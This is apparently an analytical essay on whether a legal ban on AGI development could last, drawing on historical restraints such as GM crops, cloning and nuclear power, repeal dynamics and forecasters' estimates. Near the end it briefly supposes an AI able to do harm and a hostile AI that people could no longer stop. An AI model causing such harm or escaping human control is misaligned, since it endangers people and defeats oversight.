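| Genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004; since 2015 each country may ban cultivation | Importing GM animal feed | In December 2025 negotiators agreed to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants |
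| Human cloning | Bans in many countries since the late 1990s, but no US federal statute | Cloning animals | None of note |
| Germline editing | Bans in most countries with a policy; since 2015 Congress has barred US regulators from considering trials | Laboratory research on embryos in some countries | In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium |
| Civil supersonic flight over American land | Ban since 1973 | Flying over oceans; military flights | In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban |
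| Gain-of-function research | No new US federal funding for certain virus studies from 2014 to 2017 | Privately funded and foreign research | In May 2025 Trump ordered a new funding pause |

Europe's restrictions have kept most GM crops off its farms. Farmers worldwide grow GM crops on about 200 million hectares, but EU farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize found mainly in Spain. European livestock still eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so Europe has kept most of the benefit of cheap feed through nearly thirty years of restrictions. Seed companies went on developing GM crops for farmers elsewhere.

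Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Restraint on human cloning and gene-edited babies has been nearly complete, but few people have much reason to want either. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead.

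The harm from supersonic flight was obvious before the ban. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. The 1973 ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, could still cross the Atlantic, but only 14 entered airline service. It also burned a lot of fuel, so the ban probably explains only part of the fifty-year delay.

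The first federal pause on funding for gain-of-function research lasted just over three years. It delayed particular projects, and officials exempted some of them. A funding pause can easily stop researchers who depend on public grants, but AI companies pay for their own research.

### How researchers chose their cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or chose not to build, though he says many need further investigation. His 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken*, includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, as well as mechanised sawmills, which the English avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

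Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people assume, but he is not very optimistic about restraining AI. Several of the abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn money, or depended on a single institution. AI already earns money at each stage of development, and several companies are developing it.

AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it could harm others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, then picked promising ones to study. Heninger has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for them.

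| Case | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. It also argues that regulators tend to refuse approval because they take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

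The main doubt is whether anyone could have collected the value of the restrained technologies. Clean air from nuclear power benefits millions of people who would never pay the utility for it. A vaccine maker could not have kept the trillions that an earlier end to the pandemic would have saved. An AI company can charge for its system, so it has a stronger reason to resist restraint.

#### Missing cases and weak ones

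These collections could make restraint look either rarer or more common than it is. A government that drops an idea early may leave few records, and historians may then assume the idea could never have worked. But a list of abandoned technologies will contain many that were just bad. Maas's list includes electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. He mentions their unmanly image, but weak batteries seem enough to explain the loss.

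Let L be the number of listed cases, g the fraction that were valuable and that people really did restrain, and q the fraction of all such cases that made the list. Let U be the number of valuable technologies that went ahead despite serious opposition. The share that people restrained is then

(L × g / q) / (L × g / q + U)

If L is 160 and U is 320, the share is 20 per cent when g is 25 per cent and q is 50 per cent, but 60 per cent when g is 75 per cent and q is 25 per cent. Nobody knows g, q or U, so a list of cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. The AI Impacts studies are not independent support for *Muddling Along*, because Heninger wrote them too.

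### How similar is AGI?

The table compares AGI with the five groups of technologies on features that could make restraint easier or harder. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Economic value to developers | Military value | Visibility of the activity | Was the harm plain before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Low for electricity, high for related technology | High | Partly |
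| GM crops | Moderate | Very low | High | No, and still disputed |
| Cloning and germline editing | Low so far | Low | Low until a birth | Largely, from animal experiments |
| Supersonic airliners | Low to moderate | Low for airliners, high for fighter jets | Very high | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | Low | Some | Low | Disputed |
| AGI | Potentially enormous | High | High for large training runs, but falling | Disputed |

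AGI differs from the other technologies most in its value. None of them offered private developers anything close to what AI companies hope to earn, and most had little military use. Where a technology did have military uses, governments usually protected them. The American ban on supersonic flight never applied to the air force, and the navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines after utilities stopped ordering reactors. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and secretly continued to develop them.

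AGI is most like nuclear power in visibility, at least while training takes a huge data centre. However, AI Impacts points out that a half-built reactor is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. Drug development may be a better model for regulation. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* notes that medicine regulators control research as well as the finished product, and a ban on AGI development would have to do the same.

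People disagree about the harm AGI would do, but an accident could change that quickly. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, though the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from its radiation. An AI accident might produce a similar reaction if it happened before AGI and left people able to respond.

A partial ban would also achieve less for AGI than for nuclear power. If half the world gives up nuclear power, the world avoids roughly half the accidents and waste, but a single dangerous AI system could harm everyone.

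### When industries and campaigners want the same law

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the illegal alcohol sellers and churchgoers who both wanted to ban legal sales on Sundays. The churchgoers gave a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers made money from it.

Europe's restrictions on GM crops fit this pattern best. Environmental groups feared harm to health and wildlife, and organic farmers wanted to keep GM pollen out of their fields. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argue that European chemical firms had little reason to resist the restrictions, because they had fallen behind American firms in biotechnology and sold pesticides that the new crops would replace.

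Benson describes a "uranium triangle" of American utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee, all of which wanted more nuclear reactors. Campaigners and ambitious local politicians broke up this alliance between the late 1960s and 1977, when Congress abolished the committee. An industry with strong government support can therefore lose to opponents who have little money at stake.

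There is no clear sign that alliances between safety campaigners and threatened industries made restraint last longer. The GM restrictions had such an alliance and have lasted nearly thirty years. The supersonic ban has lasted over fifty years with little help from a threatened industry, and the bans on human cloning have lasted well over twenty with none. Restraints seem to have lasted longest where few people stood to make much money by ending them. An alliance might matter more for AGI, because AI companies would fight a ban so hard that safety campaigners would need the money and members that professions and unions could provide.

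Campaigners against nuclear power could also use hearings, courts and state governments to delay each reactor, because every reactor needed a construction permit and an operating licence. Opponents of AGI lack this advantage, because an American company needs no federal licence to train an AI model. If Congress created a department like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, opponents could challenge each project there, and they might delay AGI for years without winning a permanent ban.

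## What makes a prohibition last, and how long forecasters expect delay

A ban on AGI development that became law in 2029 would have to survive five presidential elections to last until 2049. Its supporters would not need to win all five, because repealing a law is about as hard as passing one. But the ban would probably grow more costly, and the people who fought for it might retire or lose interest.

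### What keeps a restriction in force

The veto points that now make a federal AI ban hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. Repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could prevent it. Even a simple majority can be hard to find. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and used a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law they had opposed for seven years.

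Even if a president refused to enforce the ban, companies might hesitate to break it, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, one year longer than a presidential term.

Rules that a president makes alone are much easier to reverse. Since 1984 Republican presidents have withheld aid from foreign groups that provide or promote abortion, and every new Democratic president has lifted the rule. Presidents could lift and restore an AI ban in the same way if it were based on an executive order, and a company might finish building an AGI the first time the ban was lifted.

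An expiry date favors a ban's opponents, who only have to prevent its renewal. Congress banned some semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. But renewal can also become routine. The rule that stops American regulators from considering trials of gene-edited embryos is part of a yearly spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it since 2015.

A lasting ban also creates jobs that depend on it. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would employ inspectors and rule-writers, and companies would hire lawyers and auditors to deal with them. These people would know more about the subject than most legislators and would have reason to warn against repeal. But they might not all defend the ban. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power while regulating it, and the staff of an AI department who regularly approved smaller systems could come to sympathise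 with the companies they regulated.

Some AI companies might come to support a ban they had fought. If the law stopped everyone from training new models but allowed the sale of existing ones, a company with a popular model would no longer have to spend billions replacing it every year. Its product would age, but so would its rivals'. New companies would have the strongest reason to want repeal, but the ban would keep most of them from forming.

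### The transitional gains trap

In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock explained why a privilege can be hard to abolish even when it no longer makes anyone unusually rich. He called the problem the transitional gains trap.

Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and the limit lets each licence-holder earn $20,000 a year more than open competition would allow. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent, a licence will sell for

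$20,000 / 0.05 = $400,000

The people who received licences when the limit began keep the whole gain. A driver who buys one later pays $400,000 to earn an extra $20,000 a year, which is only an ordinary return, even though passengers still pay high fares. If the city abolished the limit, that driver would lose the $400,000, and so would have a strong reason to oppose the change.

New York's taxi licences, called medallions, cost $10 in 1937 and sold for over $1 million in 2014. Many drivers borrowed heavily to buy them. Medallions then lost more than four-fifths of their value, even though the city had not abolished them, because Uber and Lyft had found a legal way to sell rides without them. The trap makes repeal difficult, but it does little to stop people from getting around the rule.

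A lawyer cannot sell her licence, but she has paid tuition and spent years studying to get it. If the law kept AI out of legal work, a student might borrow $150,000 for law school, expecting the ban to last. She would have more to lose from repeal than a lawyer about to retire, and every graduating class would add people in her position. The trap therefore does most to preserve bans on deployment. A ban on development creates no licences to buy, although people would still choose careers and start businesses expecting no AGI.

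People invest more in a protected trade when they expect the protection to last longer. If buyers of taxi licences thought there was a 3 per cent chance each year that the city would abolish its limit on licences, they would want a return of 8 per cent to cover the risk, so they would pay only about $250,000 for a licence. They would also lose less if the city abolished the limit, so a ban that everyone expects to fail will have weaker defenders.

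A government can overcome opposition to lifting a restriction by compensating the people who would lose from the change. The United States limited tobacco growing through quotas from 1938, and farmers bought and rented the right to grow it. Congress ended the system in 2004 and used money from tobacco companies to pay quota owners and growers roughly $10 billion over ten years. A government could pay doctors in a similar way if it wanted to allow AI in medicine.

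### What wears a restriction down

Becker's argument implies that opposition to a ban should grow as its economic cost rises. If AGI would raise economic growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year, an economy with AGI would be about 3 per cent larger than one under a ban after one year, 34 per cent larger after ten years and 79 per cent larger after twenty.

People will resent this loss only if they can see it. If one country bans the use of AGI, its citizens can compare their wages and hospitals with those of its neighbours. Voters might be more patient with a worldwide development ban, because they would have no other country to compare theirs with.

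The ban's benefits would be hard to see too. People who kept their health insurance in 2017 knew what they would have lost, but if an AI ban prevented a disaster, nobody could point to the people it saved. Each year without a disaster would make the danger look more exaggerated. A serious accident with a permitted system would revive the fear, as Chernobyl revived fear of nuclear power.

The number of workers a ban protects can also shrink. In 1951, Oregon prohibited drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, which kept pump attendants in work. The state allowed self-service everywhere in 2023, after station owners complained that they could not find enough attendants. If young people stop training for a protected profession because they doubt the protection will last, the profession will have fewer votes and less money every year, and customers will face longer waits.

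People who depend on existing AI would keep pressing regulators to loosen a ban on development. A model trained in 2028 would have no information about the laws, medicines or software of 2038 unless its maker could train it further. Hospitals and programmers would ask for permission to update it, and each request would sound reasonable. But a regulator that allowed enough updates would be allowing the kind of training the ban was meant to stop.

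A new government threatens a ban mainly when it has a large majority. Since 1981, only the Democrats have held the House, the presidency and 60 Senate seats at once, for a few months in 2009 and 2010. If the Senate abolished its 60-vote rule to pass a ban, the next majority that opposed the ban could repeal it just as easily.

### A survival calculation

Let h be the chance that a country repeals its ban in any given year. If h stays the same, the ban survives t years with probability

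S = (1 − h)ᵗ

If the annual chance of repeal, h, is 3 per cent, a ban lasts twenty years with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. If three powers must all keep the ban and each decides independently, the probability falls to 0.54³, or 16 per cent. The 3 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often governments repeal laws like this one. The table shows how these probabilities change under other assumptions.

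| Yearly chance of repeal | One country keeps the ban for 20 years | All three powers keep it for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, each country independent | 54% | 16% |
| About 3%, two points of it from events that lead all three to repeal | 55% | 37% |
| 3%, and all three always repeal together | 54% | 54% |
| 3% at first, rising by half a point every year, each country independent | 20% | 0.8% |
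| 3% at first, falling by a tenth every year, each country independent | 77% | 45% |
| Either 1% or 5%, equally likely and the same for all three | 59% | 30% |

Links between countries help a ban last if the same events would make all of them repeal it. Convincing proof that AGI was safe might end the ban in Washington, Beijing and Brussels in the same month, so the three governments would share one large risk instead of facing three separate ones. A chain reaction, in which one country's repeal provokes the others, doesn't change the 16 per cent figure, because a ban that needs all three has already failed when the first one leaves. Trust could help more. If the others' compliance reassured each government enough to cut its yearly chance of repeal to 1 per cent, there would be a 55 per cent chance that all three kept the ban for twenty years.

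A ban is far less likely to last if the annual chance of repeal rises over time. If that chance rises by half a percentage point a year, reaching 12.5 per cent in the twentieth year, a ban in three independent powers has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting twenty years in all of them. The chance of repeal is more likely to rise if AGI's value keeps growing and people can see what they are missing. It might fall instead if officials, firms and professions built their plans around the ban.

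The longer a ban has lasted, the stronger the evidence that it is secure. Suppose a ban's yearly chance of repeal is initially thought equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. If the ban is still in force after ten years, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises to 60 per cent. A law with a 3 per cent yearly chance of repeal would have only a 16 per cent chance of lasting 60 years, yet several past bans won by threatened trades lasted longer than that. Narrow laws of that kind may have a yearly chance of repeal below 3 per cent, although writers also tend to remember the ones that lasted.

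A ban that ends early still causes some delay. With a constant 3 per cent annual chance of repeal, one country's ban would be in force for an average of about 15 of the 20 years. A ban that needed three powers acting independently, each with that same chance of repeal, would average about 9. A compute threshold could stop working sooner, even if nobody repealed it.

### Forecasts that leave out the law

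Many well-known forecasts of AGI are conditional on governments not intervening. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows down. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2034. In a note to his 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, he says that he assumes no international pause on AI research in his forecasts, but in the post he gives a 40 per cent chance of a pause at some point. Accounting for that chance should make his forecast somewhat later.

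A forecast can reasonably leave out a slowdown if its purpose is to show what a slowdown would have to prevent, but people often repeat the dates without mentioning that they assume no slowdown. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has also co-written *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, with several others.

Matthew Barnett, who later warned that an indefinite pause would require a police state, complained about this omission early on. He argued that new technologies take decades to spread, that people were overestimating how general AI was, and that regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. He said governments could easily control the few factories that make advanced chips, and their 2020 lockdowns had shown how drastically they would act against a threat. He thought regulation might delay AI's large economic effects by 20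 years.

By December 2022 he had reduced that to between 3 and 10 years. In *Updating my AI timelines* he still thought other forecasters underrated regulation, but he had become less sure how long the delays would last. His median date for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year was 2047. He leaned towards a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays or catastrophes and he wasn't fundamentally wrong about AI. Regulation accounts for only part of the gap between the two dates. Because his forecast concerns economic growth, rules that kept AI out of workplaces would count as delay even if a company had already built an AGI.

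Readers of the post disagreed about whether taxes or limits on chips would matter. One thought that doubling the price of AI chips worldwide would delay AGI by only months. Another saw a better than 10 per cent chance of controls that cut the computation available to the largest developers by over 99 per cent. If the largest training runs went on growing about fivefold a year from a lower level, halving the supply would cost developers

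ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months, while a 99 per cent cut would cost them 2.9 years. Even a drastic cut does not delay AGI by decades if growth then resumes at the old rate. A law would have to hold computation down year after year.

Alexander's post gives more support to a long delay in using AGI. He sees a 50 per cent chance that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI doing half of them, and he attributes almost all of that chance to regulation. He argues that the gap could be shorter because AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it, such as connecting to a company's systems and planning staff training. He also notes that regulators have delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years, and he expects AI to be shown to work first in jobs that need no government approval, which would make it easier to get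 approval for the rest.

### Would a scare set AGI back by decades?

Of these forecasters, Klee expects the longest delay, predicting that a notorious AI mishap will lead to a few decades or more of regulation. Klee's essay argued for a 2 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, while the organisers of the essay contest had put it at 20 per cent.

The essay takes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as its model. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out twelve days earlier. An executive at the reactor maker Westinghouse had called it a "character assassination of an entire industry". Nobody died in the accident, but 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September. Klee thinks AI developers are making the executive's mistake of treating public opinion as a minor obstacle.

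Klee imagines several incidents that could have this effect. In one, an automated security system keeps a school locked during a shooting, and parents demand that a human be able to override every AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration takes control of AI development. Klee says that none of these would end AI research, but that enough regulation could make a new model as slow and expensive to develop as a new drug. The armed forces might also take over the field after an accident with an autonomous weapon.

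The nuclear comparison is weaker than Klee suggests, because American regulation had tightened and many utilities had cancelled orders years before the accident. Klee's prediction about public opinion looks better, given how far American voters had turned against AI by November 2026. But public anger had not produced anything close to the regulation Klee expected. The AI laws that had passed were narrow, local or mainly about disclosure.

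Klee also expects China to follow the West, since its government has often put social stability and its own control ahead of economic growth. Klee's examples include China's harsh COVID-19 lockdowns, which the government abandoned in December 2022, after less than three years, as protests spread and the economy suffered. The lockdowns show that the government will accept a very damaging restriction, but not that it will keep one for decades.

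Alexander estimates a 50% chance that, before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. He thinks such an event could come from a system clever enough to do harm but too erratic to wait for a better opportunity. Less dramatic failures, such as a car crash, might look like ordinary bugs and change little.

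### The chance that regulation blocks AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 30 per cent chance that human regulation derails AGI by that year, assuming the necessary technology and factories are on track. They reasoned that machines able to think and talk would alarm defence officials and make workers fear for their livelihoods, so governments would intervene.

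The 30 per cent is an estimate of the chance that regulation delays AGI past 2043, not that it delays AGI for decades. The forecasters expected that if AGI came before 2043, it would come near the end of the period, so a law that delayed it from 2041 to 2044 would count as derailing it. They also required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, so rules that kept cheap robots out of warehouses could stop AI from qualifying. They advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to assume a substantially lower chance of derailment, and more people expect AGI that soon now than in 2023.

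Erdil and Besiroglu judged regulation "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33 per cent. Their estimate covers more than development bans, because a deployment ban could block such growth without delaying AGI. They doubt governments could hold growth to its historical rate for several decades. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little energy, and they see no reason why AI's costs could not eventually fall that far.

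They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, but one that gives up AGI might lose a huge increase in output and a decisive military advantage. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four countries have built nuclear weapons (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), about one every 14 or 15 years. If countries broke an AGI ban at that rate and a single breach was enough to end it, the ban would have about a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

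Nuclear arms control began after several countries already had the bomb, so it offers no example of governments preventing a first one. But it has kept nuclear weapons out of most countries for more than half a century. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that few technologies in history could raise output tenfold, and they leave open whether more valuable technologies face shorter regulatory delays.

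Their position has since hardened. According to Fortune, both moved with Matthew Barnett from the research group Epoch AI to Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that bans on such technologies "only delay the inevitable". They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

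Skeptics of a lasting ban accept that human cloning is an exception, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They point to encryption, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s until the software spread across the internet. AGI could be easier to restrict than encryption, which runs on any computer, because training an AGI may need a great many chips for some years yet.

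The essay was written by people with a commercial interest in automation, and it mostly argues about whether AGI will arrive rather than when. Simultaneous discovery shows that one inventor's restraint rarely matters, but it does not show what would happen if every government enforced the same law. A thirty-year ban that eventually failed would be consistent with the essay's argument. The essay does give a reason to expect AGI soon after a ban ended. It estimates that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

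Alexander thinks a well-designed pause could delay artificial general intelligence by 20 to 50 years. Under such a pause, the United States and China would inspect each other's data centres and limit training to a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of models thoroughly. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better technology would eventually let small groups outside the two countries' control race ahead. If Washington asked for negotiations today, he would give them a 15 per cent chance of producing a good agreement. His estimate rises to 40 per cent when he allows for a frightening accident, growing public alarm or a different American government.

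If each of the two countries had an independent 3 per cent chance of leaving the pause in any year, the pause would have a 30 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If the 40 per cent is also right, the chance of getting a pause and keeping it that long would be about 12 per cent. The chance of delaying AGI itself by twenty years would be lower still, because the two governments could meet Alexander's deadline by agreeing to a pause when AGI already existed. His deadline is the point at which people could no longer stop a hostile AI, and he thinks there is an even chance that it will come ten years or more after AGI.
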